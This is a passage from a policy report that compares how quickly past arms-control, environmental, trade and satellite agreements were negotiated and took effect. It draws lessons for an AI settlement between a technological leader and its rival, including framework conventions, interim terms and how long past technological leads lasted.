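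One explanation for the speed of some treaties is that the strongest states had already agreed. The NPT took 29 months to go from the first American draft to a complete joint American-Soviet draft, and six more to reach signature. For the BWC, the corresponding figures are 25 months and eight. Moser and Rose found that trade talks with more parties take longer, but in these two cases dozens of governments accepted a text fairly quickly once Washington and Moscow had written it. Writing it took the two of them much longer, so their agreement shortened only the last stage. American allies caused much of the NPT's delay in 1967, so a leading state would have to allow time for its own allies as well as its rival. Agreement among the strongest states can't explain the landmine convention, which went ahead without it.

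Weak verification may also have shortened some negotiations. The governments that negotiated the PTBT had argued for years about inspections, and they finished the treaty within days of dropping them. Negotiators spent most of a year on the NPT's safeguards, which Moscow was willing to leave out. The BWC had no verification and still took 33 months to negotiate, about as long as the CTBT and the NPT, which both have inspections. But that comparison is weaker evidence, because these treaties differ in many other ways.

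The PTBT and the BWC both left out inspections, with very different results. Cheating on the PTBT was difficult because it covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The BWC covered work that can be hidden in an ordinary laboratory, and the Soviet Union violated it for about twenty years. AI training can also be hidden, so an AI agreement reached quickly by leaving out verification would carry the same risk.

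Governments can also save time by leaving out unwilling states. The landmine convention is the clearest example. The PTBT needed only three ratifications and entered into force in two months, while the CTBT needs 44 and has not entered into force after thirty years. But states that are left out remain free to do what the members have given up. France and China stayed out of the PTBT and tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and India stayed out of the NPT and built a nuclear arsenal. An AI settlement could leave out most countries at first, but it would have to include China and the United States.

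The Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) was in force 100 days after Khrushchev's offer, whereas treaties between only Washington and Moscow took at least 16 months after the last large obstacle was gone. Even a short technological lead could last longer than 100 days. Both superpowers readily accepted the ban because it let them keep developing nuclear weapons. An equally mild limit on AI would do little to stop a rival from catching up.

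## Framework conventions followed by protocols

Governments can also sign early by leaving the limits out of the first treaty and adding them later. The first treaty, a framework convention, states aims, creates institutions and sets rules for later decisions. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2018) lists the articles of one such treaty, which cover general obligations, research, exchange of information, a conference of the members, a secretariat, voting, and procedures for adopting protocols. A protocol is a later treaty that contains the limits, and each member decides separately whether to ratify it. Some protocols allow adjustments, which change an existing limit by a vote and bind every member without further ratification. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is also a framework convention.

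A state with a shrinking lead could use this method to settle membership and voting rules while it was still ahead. But it would then negotiate the limits when it had less to offer.

### The ozone treaties

In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, concluded that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which blocks ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. The United States and some Nordic countries soon banned CFCs in most aerosols. According to *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Andersen and Sarma, 2002), governments tried to harmonise their national policies from 1979 to 1981, when the governing council of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) set up a negotiating group. The group had a draft convention in 1982, and the first specific proposal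 to control CFCs followed in 1983.

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985 without any controls because they could not agree on them. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that this disappointed many people. But the delegates also passed a resolution telling UNEP to reopen talks after a workshop on the science and the costs of control, and to aim for a binding protocol in 1987. According to Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), European industry opposed the resolution, which passed with help from Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands. Governments planned these talks before they knew about the Antarctic ozone hole, which British scientists reported two months after the convention was adopted, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*.

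Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol opened in December 1986. Nine months later, on 16 September 1987, 24 states signed the protocol, which required them to halve their consumption of the main CFCs from 1986 levels. It entered into force on 1 January 1989.

### Why nine months was enough

The scientific case for the Montreal Protocol was weaker at the signing than it looks now. Benedick (2005), who was the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and that most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly. Governments did have the same data, because about 150 scientists of various nationalities had spent more than a year on a joint assessment. Proof that ozone was thinning over populated regions came only in March 1988, six months after the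 signing.

American industry wanted its foreign competitors to face the same rules. A coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before the talks began. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) explains that without a treaty, the courts would probably have forced the American government to impose cuts only at home. European producers had more to lose from a treaty and resisted it. Benedick's delegation once came across an official European Community instruction typed on the letterhead of Atochem, a French manufacturer.

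The United States nearly abandoned its position in the last months of negotiation. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and several other officials opposed a cut as deep as 50%. In May 1987 President Reagan's economic advisers estimated that the benefits of a freeze followed by a 20% cut were about 100 times the costs, and judged that a further 30% cut also appeared worthwhile. Reagan approved the deeper cut in late June, less than three months before the signing.

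Most substitutes for CFCs arrived after the protocol. According to Benedick, the treaty set targets that existing technology could not meet, and manufacturers began competing to develop replacements because they knew the CFC market would shrink. AT&T, for example, announced a citrus-based fluid for cleaning circuit boards. Benedick was defending a treaty he had helped negotiate, and American companies may have accepted controls in 1986 partly because they already thought substitutes were within reach. Even so, the protocol made research on substitutes more profitable, and as substitutes became cheaper, it became easier to agree on deeper cuts.

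Trade measures discouraged countries from staying out. The protocol, as reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of entry into force. Later rules also banned exports to non-members. Non-members therefore could not take over the production that members gave up and sell it back to them, and their market shrank with each new member. Poorer countries needed other inducements. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and related chemicals per person got ten extra years to comply.

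### Tightening the limits

Members could adjust the limits by a two-thirds majority if they could not reach consensus. In the 1987 text, that majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the largest consumers could block a change. An adjustment bound all members, including those that had voted against it, and normally took effect six months after official notice.

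By early 1988 the protocol's 50% cut was clearly too weak. *Global environmental politics*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that praise for the protocol may have been premature because ozone loss appeared to be accelerating. Members tightened the limits in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in November 1992. The Copenhagen adjustments took effect ten months later and required industrialised countries to end nearly all CFC use by January 1996.

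Adding a new chemical was slower because it required an amendment, which members had to ratify. The London Amendment of June 1990 took 26 months to enter into force. Such amendments expanded the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90. World production of ozone-depleting substances fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 23,000 in 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

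### Nine months or eight years

The Montreal Protocol was signed about eight years after governments began trying to harmonise their policies in 1979, and it entered into force after almost ten years. It took only nine months to sign and 25 months to enter into force if the count starts in December 1986. The shorter count suggests that governments can agree on costly limits within a year, even when the science is uncertain, but the longer count suggests that the protocol was quick only because so much work came before it.

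The longer count, which starts with formal talks on the Vienna Convention, is the better guide for a leader that has no framework with its rival. By the counting rule used here, those talks opened in January 1982, and the first limits became binding 84 months later. But the convention probably saved little time, because it entered into force only in September 1988, a year after governments signed the protocol. The resolution with its 1987 target, the workshops and the shared assessment were more useful, and governments could have had all of them without a treaty. Governments also spent some of the 84 months waiting for interests to change, since the 1983 proposal failed and a similar one succeeded four years later.

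### The climate treaties

Governments used the same method for climate change, with less success. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change opened for signature in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992 and entered into force in March 1994. It obliged members to report their emissions and adopt policies to limit them, but not to cut them by any fixed amount. *What Makes International Agreements Work* (O'Brien and Gowan, 2012) observes that compliance has been extremely high and that the treaty requires little.

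The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, bound a group of developed countries to bring their emissions in 2008–2012 to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels. Developing countries had no targets. The protocol could take effect only after developed countries accounting for 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States declined to ratify, so the others had to wait for Russia, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below 1990 levels, but in 2005 they were 30% above that target, and it later withdrew without penalty.

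A summit in Copenhagen in 2009 failed to produce new binding targets. In 2011 governments decided to negotiate an agreement for all countries, and they adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015. It requires every member to submit a plan for its own emissions, renew it every five years and report on progress. Members choose their own targets and have no legal duty to meet them, so the agreement covers many more countries than the Kyoto Protocol did.

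The difference from ozone is partly due to the size of the problem. O'Brien and Gowan argue that governments could accept deep cuts in Montreal because the agreement was narrow, whereas greenhouse gases come from almost every part of an economy. The climate treaties also lack the ozone treaties' trade bans, and one American objection to Kyoto was that industry would move to countries without limits. Members of the climate convention never agreed on a rule for voting on protocols, so adopting one takes consensus. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, delay is always possible under unanimity, which suggests that needing consensus would slow negotiations, but with only two cases it's hard to say how much the rule mattered.

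### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted its Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks. To reach agreement, members postponed the most disputed part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments developed from them. The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026) reports that countries cannot sign the agreement until they complete the annex.

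In the talks on the annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement, developing countries, especially in Africa, want a guarantee that if they share pathogens they will get the resulting products. European governments fear that compulsory sharing would discourage research. Under the draft described in DCNews' *Tratatul pandemiilor rămâne blocat. OMS extinde negocierile pentru vaccinuri*, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to 20% of their output during a pandemic and donate at least half of that share. Members missed their May 2026 deadline and extended the talks by up to a year. In July the African states and the European Union proposed rival systems. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that both included binding contracts but differed over where to keep pathogens and genetic data and when the duty to share benefits should begin.

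In November 2026 members repeated their aim of finishing the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement then needs 60 ratifications. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired an independent panel on pandemics, estimated in May 2026 that it could be two to three years from taking effect. Postponing the annex let governments announce a treaty that has not yet bound any of them.

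The table applies the counting rule to all six agreements. It uses the date each opened for signature, which for Kyoto and Paris was a few months after adoption.

| Agreement | First proposal | Formal talks open | Signature | Entry into force | Months, proposal to talks | Months, talks to signature | Months, signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | May 1981 | January 1982 | March 1985 | September 1988 | 8 | 38 | 42 |
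| Montreal Protocol | April 1983 | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 44 | 9 | 16 |
| Climate convention | December 1988 | February 1991 | June 1992 | March 1994 | 26 | 16 | 21 |
| Kyoto Protocol | September 1994 | August 1995 | March 1998 | February 2005 | 11 | 31 | 83 |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | May 2012 | April 2016 | November 2016 | 5 | 47 | 7 |
| Pandemic Agreement | November 2020 | February 2022 | Not yet open | Not in force | 15 | – | – |

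From the opening of talks on the framework to the first binding limits, the ozone sequence took seven years and the climate sequence fourteen.

### Do shallow agreements deepen?

Supporters of framework conventions expect governments to accept stronger obligations once they have met regularly, shared data and become used to the rules. George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom disputed this in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000), arguing that agreements which start with many members and weak obligations rarely become much more demanding. One likely reason is that a government that joined because the treaty required little will resist attempts to make it require more.

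The climate treaties fit this criticism, and O'Brien and Gowan treat Montreal as the exception among environmental agreements. The process can be slow even among friendly neighbours. Alpine countries signed a convention to protect the Alps in 1991, but most of its protocols entered into force only in December 2002, according to IEADB, a database of environmental treaties.

Defenders of the method can reply that the Vienna Convention set no limits, and that less than eight years later, in Copenhagen, governments committed to ending nearly all CFC use in industrialised countries. This is a strong example of deepening, but it doesn't answer the whole criticism, because members made deep cuts among themselves before most of the world joined. Only 28 countries adopted the Vienna Convention and 24 signed the protocol in Montreal. India and China stayed out until members agreed in London in 1990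 to help developing countries pay for compliance.

A framework between the United States and China would also start with few members, so the criticism applies to it less directly. The bigger doubt is whether the two countries' interests would change as interests in CFCs did. Further cuts in CFCs became cheaper as substitutes improved, but further limits on AI might become harder to accept because governments would be giving up more valuable systems.

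### What a leader could settle early

The history of the ozone treaties suggests that favourable voting weights are a poor use of the bargaining power a technological lead gives. The 1987 voting rule favoured the largest consumers of ozone-depleting chemicals, as Forethought's draft AI treaty would favour the United States. In June 1990, less than 18 months after the protocol took effect, members agreed to replace it with a rule requiring separate majorities of developing countries and of the other members. The large consumers gave up their advantage at the same meeting that created the compliance fund, when they needed India and China to join. A rival that had caught up in AI could likewise demand new weights as a condition of staying in the treaty. Secretariats, reporting duties and expert panels probably last longer, because a rival would gain less by changing them.

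A framework convention postpones the limits, which are what a leader most wants. The United States could accept this delay in the ozone talks because its bargaining position did not depend on a shrinking lead. The trade bans became more effective as more countries joined. A leader in AI would have a similar advantage only if the treaty's members controlled something that outsiders could not soon make for themselves, such as the most advanced chips.

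If the leading country gave its rival access to its technology when they signed the framework, it would have little left to offer in exchange for limits in a later protocol. It could withhold access until the rival accepted a protocol, but then the rival would have less reason to sign the framework. A similar problem exists in the pandemic talks, where countries that hold pathogens do not want to share them before they know what they will get in return.

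Negotiating a framework and then a protocol may also take longer than a lead lasts. The quickest framework in the table took 16 months to negotiate and the quickest protocol took nine. Even with no pre-negotiation and no gap between the two, the protocol would be signed after 25 months and take effect after 41. A leader that expected its rival to catch up within two years would do better to put at least one binding limit in the first treaty, with a rule for adjusting it later.

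## Interim and provisional agreements

An interim agreement puts at least one limit into effect immediately and leaves the rest for later, whereas a framework convention postpones the limits. An interim agreement usually has an end date and commits the parties to negotiate a fuller text. It should take less time to negotiate, since the parties can leave out issues they cannot yet settle and each gives up less by accepting temporary terms. Bearce and colleagues found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate, which is consistent with this.

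Some interim agreements lapse on a fixed date, while others continue until a fuller agreement replaces them. This difference determines which side gains from stalling the negotiations.

### Applying a treaty before it enters into force

States can also apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this for all or part of a treaty if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, a state can stop applying the treaty by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

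Applying a treaty provisionally creates binding obligations. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitral tribunal still ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, because Russia had been applying the treaty provisionally.

Provisional application can also let inspections start early. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, it agreed to apply the convention during the 30 days before its membership took effect, and inspectors reached Damascus within that time. In the inequality used in this report, provisional application reduces E, the time from signature to entry into force, to almost nothing. It does not shorten the talks, and a government still needs the legal authority at home to carry out the terms.

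### Intelsat's interim terms

The closest case of a technological leader setting terms early is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account for this purpose. The United States launched the first communications satellite in 1958, the Soviet Union followed in 1965, and France and Germany launched the first European one in 1974.

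President Kennedy publicly committed the United States to a global satellite system in May 1961. He wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. His administration also wanted to prevent a monopoly by AT&T, the American telephone company, which had plans for its own satellites and little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. In August 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with three directors appointed by the president, to build the system with other countries. The government had not consulted any of those countries and had given little thought to how the partnership would work.

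Canada and Britain asked for the first discussions, which took place in September 1962. European governments met three times in 1963 to decide whether and how to join. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that they lacked the technology. American, European, Canadian, Japanese and Australian officials met in Rome in February 1964. Governments signed the interim agreements in Washington on 20 August, two years after the American law and six months after the Rome meeting.

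The United States had about 60% of the votes on the committee that ran Intelsat. Votes depended on expected use of the satellites, estimated from international telephone traffic and long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam. New members could take no more than 17% between them, so the American share would stay above half. This let the United States win any ordinary vote and block any proposal. On 14 important subjects, it also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so it needed some European support.

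The text, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), limited how long the Europeans could delay decisions. If the committee had not agreed within 60 days on the type of satellite for global coverage, or on certain budgets, contracts and launches, the extra votes required fell from 12.5% to 8.5%. In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

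The interim Intelsat agreement entered into force on the day it was signed, because it needed only two governments to sign without reservation. A government that needed approval at home could sign and apply the agreement provisionally. Its signature lapsed if, within nine months of the date the agreement opened for signature, it had neither approved the agreement nor begun applying it provisionally. Comsat became Intelsat's manager, and Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965.

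MacAskill and Hadshar attribute the speed partly to American urgency, since telephone companies planned to lay new transatlantic cables that could make satellites unprofitable. The United States also kept the talks small by leaving out the United Nations, where it feared Soviet delay and expected developing countries to demand one vote per state. The Europeans further reduced the number of parties by negotiating as a bloc, although the United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. Both sides could also postpone their hardest disagreements. Everyone expected American dominance to decline, so the Europeans accepted weak terms in exchange for a promise to renegotiate.

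### What the United States gave up

The interim agreement required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and the United States to convene a conference within three months of the report. The target for a definitive agreement to take effect was 1 January 1970, but the interim terms stayed in force until a new agreement replaced them. American negotiators had wanted those terms to last as long as possible, so they lost little if the talks ran late.

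The definitive talks opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. The first conference adopted an agenda and decision-making rules and appointed a committee to narrow the proposals. A year later, Japan and Australia offered a compromise, and a working group spent the rest of 1970 turning it into a draft. A final conference agreed the text in May 1971, and it opened for signature that August, exactly seven years after the interim agreements. It entered into force in February 1973, 37 months late. In an interview for the COMSAT History Project, Abbott Washburn, who took part on the American side, attributed the delay partly to Intelsat's members, who by then numbered some 69 and wanted an international organisation, not one dominated by the United States.

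The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) limited each member to 40% of the votes on the new board of governors, however much it used the system. Important decisions needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors. The United States could block a decision under the two-thirds rule, but the other governors could overrule it unless at least three of them sided with it. Each member state also had one vote in an assembly. Comsat's management contract was to end six years after the agreement entered into force. Members could set up separate international systems after consulting Intelsat, which could only make recommendations. The United States had wanted such systems to remain prohibited.

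The United States made these concessions while it was still far ahead. The first European communications satellite was launched on an American rocket more than a year after the new agreement took effect, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. The concessions therefore resulted more from the 1964 promise to renegotiate and the growth in membership than from Europe catching up. A leader that agrees to renegotiate on a fixed schedule may have to give up its terms before its lead ends.

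The United States still benefited from the interim period. It kept its favourable voting terms for eight and a half years, and Comsat managed the system for about 15. During that time Intelsat chose geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the ground and could serve simple, portable ground stations. The American military preferred these satellites, and they suited developing countries better than the lower ones AT&T had been working on. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969. If the early technical choices mattered most, the United States gave up relatively little by accepting less influence later.

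But Intelsat was an agreement between the United States and its allies. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a smaller rival system, Intersputnik, in the early 1970s. Because of the American lead, countries that could not build satellites accepted American terms, but the Soviet Union, which could build its own, did not.

### An Intelsat for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar propose Intelsat as one model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). A few allied governments would sign interim terms with weighted votes and negotiate permanent terms later. Other countries could join with more limited access to the technology. Forethought's draft treaty follows this design, with permanent terms due within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. China could join, but not as a founding member. Members would need the project's approval to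 train models above a set amount of computation.

The timing may not work as it did for Intelsat. The Europeans accepted poor terms in 1964 because they expected to be stronger by the time they renegotiated. If AGI gave the project's leading country a much larger advantage, its allies might be weaker five years later, and a promise to renegotiate would be worth little to them. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that the United States, for its part, may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance to grow. To protect the allies, the proposal that accompanies Forethought's draft treaty would give every founding member's leadership access to switches that can shut down the project's data centres, but the draft itself does not include the switches.

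They also expect some parts of an AI agreement to be harder. The United States did not depend on allies for satellite technology, but it needs Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines for AI, so its allies could demand more. Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data. A government would be reluctant to allow this for a technology with more important military uses. But the benefits could be so large that allies would accept a small share.

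In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) prefers private companies open to investors worldwide. He argues that a treaty organisation would take longer to set up than a company, would need a great deal of public money, and would not by itself stop anyone from running a competing project. Intelsat's history supports the first and third claims. Comsat had ordered the first satellite before governments signed the interim agreements, and Intersputnik and several national and regional systems followed. But Comsat raised $200 million from investors, so the model does not always need public money, although a dominant AI project would need far more than that.

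Bostrom concedes that governments might see an intergovernmental project as more legitimate, and that its foreign members could more easily avoid American tax on their profits. China might also be more willing to close its own projects in favour of a joint organisation than an American company, though he considers either outcome remote at present. Under both proposals, the leading state has no settlement with its main rival unless that rival agrees to join or to stop.

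### The SALT I Interim Agreement

According to NTI, the interim agreement in SALT I barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, and from converting launchers for light or older missiles to take modern heavy ones. It also limited the United States to 710 submarine missile launchers on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union to 950 on 62, and each could reach its limit only by retiring older launchers.

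Both governments could replace old missiles with better ones and enlarge their silos by 10–15%. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. The United States declared that it would regard mobile land-based missiles as inconsistent with the agreement's aims, but the text did not ban them. Because each side could keep improving its forces, the freeze was fairly easy to accept, and the arms race moved from launchers to warheads.

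The two governments promised to observe the terms while awaiting formal acceptance, so the limits applied in practice from 26 May 1972, a little over four months before entry into force. Article VII obliged them to continue negotiating, and the United States warned that it might have grounds to withdraw from the ABM Treaty if they did not reach a more complete agreement within five years.

The United States and the Soviet Union had not agreed on a permanent replacement when the SALT I Interim Agreement's five-year term ended on 3 October 1977. On 23 September the United States had announced that it would keep honouring the agreement during the SALT II talks if the Soviet Union did the same, and the Soviet Union made a similar announcement two days later. The United States did not carry out its threat to leave the ABM Treaty, and stayed in it until 2002. The freeze on launchers held after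 the agreement expired, though neither side was obliged to keep it. Both could watch the other's silos by satellite, and neither had much reason to resume building launchers when it could add warheads instead.

The same restraint reduced the pressure to finish SALT II. If the freeze had collapsed in October 1977, both governments would have faced a new race in launchers. Instead, two short announcements let them negotiate for another 20 months. However, the talks were already stuck over cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber, and losing the freeze might have ended them.

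### The GATT and the Iran accord

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade shows how long a temporary arrangement can last. Governments finished negotiating it in October 1947 and expected to place it under a new International Trade Organization. Eight of them, including the United States and Britain, began applying it provisionally on 1 January 1948. They agreed to follow many of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, so they could keep older protectionist measures, and any of them could leave with 60 days' notice. The United States could join the agreement under powers Congress had already granted, but joining the new organization needed congressional approval, and President Truman gave up seeking it in 1950.

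The GATT then governed much of world trade provisionally until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. With a working tariff agreement in place, governments had less need for an organisation, and they did without one for 47 years. Meanwhile, they completed eight rounds of talks, several of which cut tariffs deeply. A provisional agreement can therefore delay the treaty it was meant to precede while its members make progress by other means.

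The interim nuclear accord with Iran, by contrast, led to a fuller agreement within two years. Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China concluded it in Geneva on 24 November 2013, about six weeks after talks opened with Iran's new government. American and Iranian officials had already held secret preparatory meetings in Oman. On 20 January 2014 Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and installing centrifuges, and it began diluting or converting its more highly enriched stock and giving inspectors daily access to its two enrichment plants. In return it got sanctions relief that the American government valued at about $7 billion.

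This freeze mattered because Iran had been getting closer to being able to make a bomb, so each month of talks without it would have weakened the other side's position. Critics, including Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, argued that relaxing sanctions would remove Iran's reason to concede more. The governments kept the main restrictions on oil and banking in place and extended the accord twice when talks overran. The full agreement was reached on 14 July 2015, and its main limits and the wider sanctions relief took effect in January 2016. The United States withdrew from the agreement in May 2018.

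An AI leader could try the same exchange by offering its rival a small part of the benefits for a freeze and keeping the rest for a final agreement. For the accord with Iran, governments could expand an existing inspection system, which an AI freeze would lack. International inspectors were already working at Iran's declared nuclear sites and knew how to measure enriched uranium.

### Ending a limit on AI

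Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how an agreement on AI should end, assuming that NATO members and China agree to cap the computing power used to train a model. None of the treaties he surveyed, which include START I and the NPT, states what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. Their exit provisions mostly deal with a member that wants to leave early.

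Finke proposes a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the ceiling safely. These conditions would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. Finke compares this to the Vienna Convention on ozone, where governments also postponed what they did not yet know how to specify. But because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion did, he would apply the limits from the start and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

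A fixed term is easy to verify and has many precedents, but its end date does not depend on whether AI has become safer. Finke also warns that developers who expected the agreement to end could spend its last years preparing to expand, and that lobbyists could organise around the deadline. The country with the most chips would gain most from expiry, which would strengthen the American position in renewal talks if the United States still had more of them. But the ceiling would not stop improvements in algorithms and training data, so a rival could catch up in those while the limits lasted.

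An extension would need agreement too, so a party that wanted the limits to end could refuse. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead, but a great power would be unlikely to accept that unless it belonged to the group.

Finke would let a member withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, mainly in case an outside state began building a data centre large enough to compete. He bases the four months on the fastest construction of such a facility so far. This notice period is shorter than about 70% of those in a study of 86 international agreements. It would keep members ahead of an outsider, but a member could also leave and begin a larger training run four months later. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, he would leave the withdrawal clause out.

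### What renegotiation costs

The table compares how long the four interim arrangements took with how long they lasted before a fuller agreement took effect.

| Interim arrangement | Formal talks open | Takes effect | Months | Fuller agreement takes effect | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | February 1964 | August 1964 | 6 | February 1973 | 102 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | November 1969 | October 1972 | 35 | December 1994 (START I) | 266 |
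| GATT | April 1947 | January 1948 | 9 | January 1995 (WTO) | 564 |
| Iran accord | October 2013 | January 2014 | 3 | January 2016 | 24 |

Three of the four interim or provisional agreements took effect within nine months of the opening of formal talks, compared with 25 months for the quickest protocol under the ozone or climate conventions. The exception, SALT I, is the best match for an AI settlement because it was a first agreement between rivals. The times for the other three are also short partly because they leave out earlier contacts. Intelsat took 23 months counting from the first discussions with Canada and Britain, and the GATT took 15 months from the first meeting of its preparatory committee in October 1946.

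A leader has to weigh that speed against weaker terms later. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it gets 65% of the gains from an agreement for five years and 50% after that, and discounts the future at 10% a year. The first five years make up a little under 40% of the agreement's present value, so the leader's average share is about 56%. A permanent 56% share would be worth the same. If the interim terms lasted eight and a half years before a replacement was ready, as with Intelsat, the average would rise above 58%. If the gains from AI grew quickly, the early years would make up less of the total, so favourable interim terms would be worth less.

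The rival can make the same calculation, so it would prefer an early end date, or a right to withdraw quickly, to terms that continue until both sides agree to change them. Intelsat's members could leave on three months' notice, but leaving meant losing access to a system they could not replace. A rival that had caught up in AI by the renewal date would lose much less by withdrawing.

An interim agreement is therefore most useful to a leader if it slows the rival's progress, as the freeze on Iran's programme did. If it only fixes voting shares or divides the benefits, the lead keeps shrinking while the agreement is in force. A freeze on both sides would preserve the lead for a while, but the rival would want something in return, as the Soviet Union's refusal of a freeze in 1964 suggests. Allowing improvements, as SALT I did, would make a freeze easier to accept but less effective.

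These cases offer mixed support for the fear that an interim agreement removes the pressure for a fuller one. The GATT fits, since its planned trade organisation was never created, and reduced pressure may partly explain the slow progress of SALT II. But governments did replace Intelsat's interim terms and the interim Iran accord with fuller agreements. The Europeans still wanted more control over Intelsat, and Iran still wanted the remaining sanctions lifted. To keep a rival negotiating in the same way, a technological leader would need to hold back something the rival would still want on the renewal date and could not by then make for itself.

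## How long past technological leads lasted

A leader can withhold a technology only until its rival is able to make it. The table covers seven well-known military leads. It dates bombs by their first test, ships and aircraft by their entry into service, and satellites by their first successful flight. The last column shows how the length of each lead changes if a different event or rival is used.

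| Technology | Leader's first | Rival's first | Gap in months | With another end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 34 | Equal numbers: not reached by 1914 |
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 | Equal stockpiles, around 1978: about 33 years |
| Thermonuclear bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 | Simpler Soviet design, August 1953: 9 months |
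| Reconnaissance satellite | United States, August 1960 | Soviet Union, April 1962 | 20 | Images sent by radio, December 1976 to December 1982: 72 months |
| Nuclear submarine with 16 missiles | United States, December 1959 | Soviet Union, November 1967 | 95 | First ballistic missile fired from any submarine: Soviet Union ahead, September 1955 |
| Stealth aircraft | United States (F-117), October 1983 | China (J-20), September 2017 | 407 | Counting from the American F-22, December 2005: 141 months |
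| Satellite navigation | United States (GPS), February 1978 | Soviet Union (GLONASS), October 1982 | 56 | Full GPS, April 1995, to China's global service, July 2020: 303 months |

The median gap is 49 months, but some other leads were much shorter. Germany released chlorine gas at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain used it at Loos five months later. The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite less than four months later.

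### When a lead counts as over

In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin dates the American atomic monopoly from the first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The Soviet Union first dropped an atomic bomb from an aircraft in October 1951, and it had no intercontinental missile in service until January 1960, fourteen and a half years after the American test. By common estimates, its total stockpile did not pass the American one until about 1978.

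The length of Britain's lead in battleships also depends on how it is measured. HMS Dreadnought, which carried ten heavy guns and hardly any medium ones, made every older battleship obsolete. Germany's first dreadnought, SMS Nassau, entered service 34 months later but still had piston engines, while HMS Dreadnought had turbines. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, say Germany needed three to five years to copy the British design. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets had similar hit rates, about 2.3% for German shells and 2.45% for British ones. But 1914-1918-Online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016) notes that Britain never lost its lead in battleships and had 29 dreadnoughts when the war began.

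A leader can also lose its lead and then regain it. The first American reconnaissance satellites dropped their film to Earth in capsules, and the Soviet Union matched them in 20 months. The United States began sending images by radio in 1976, and the Soviet Union took six years to do the same.

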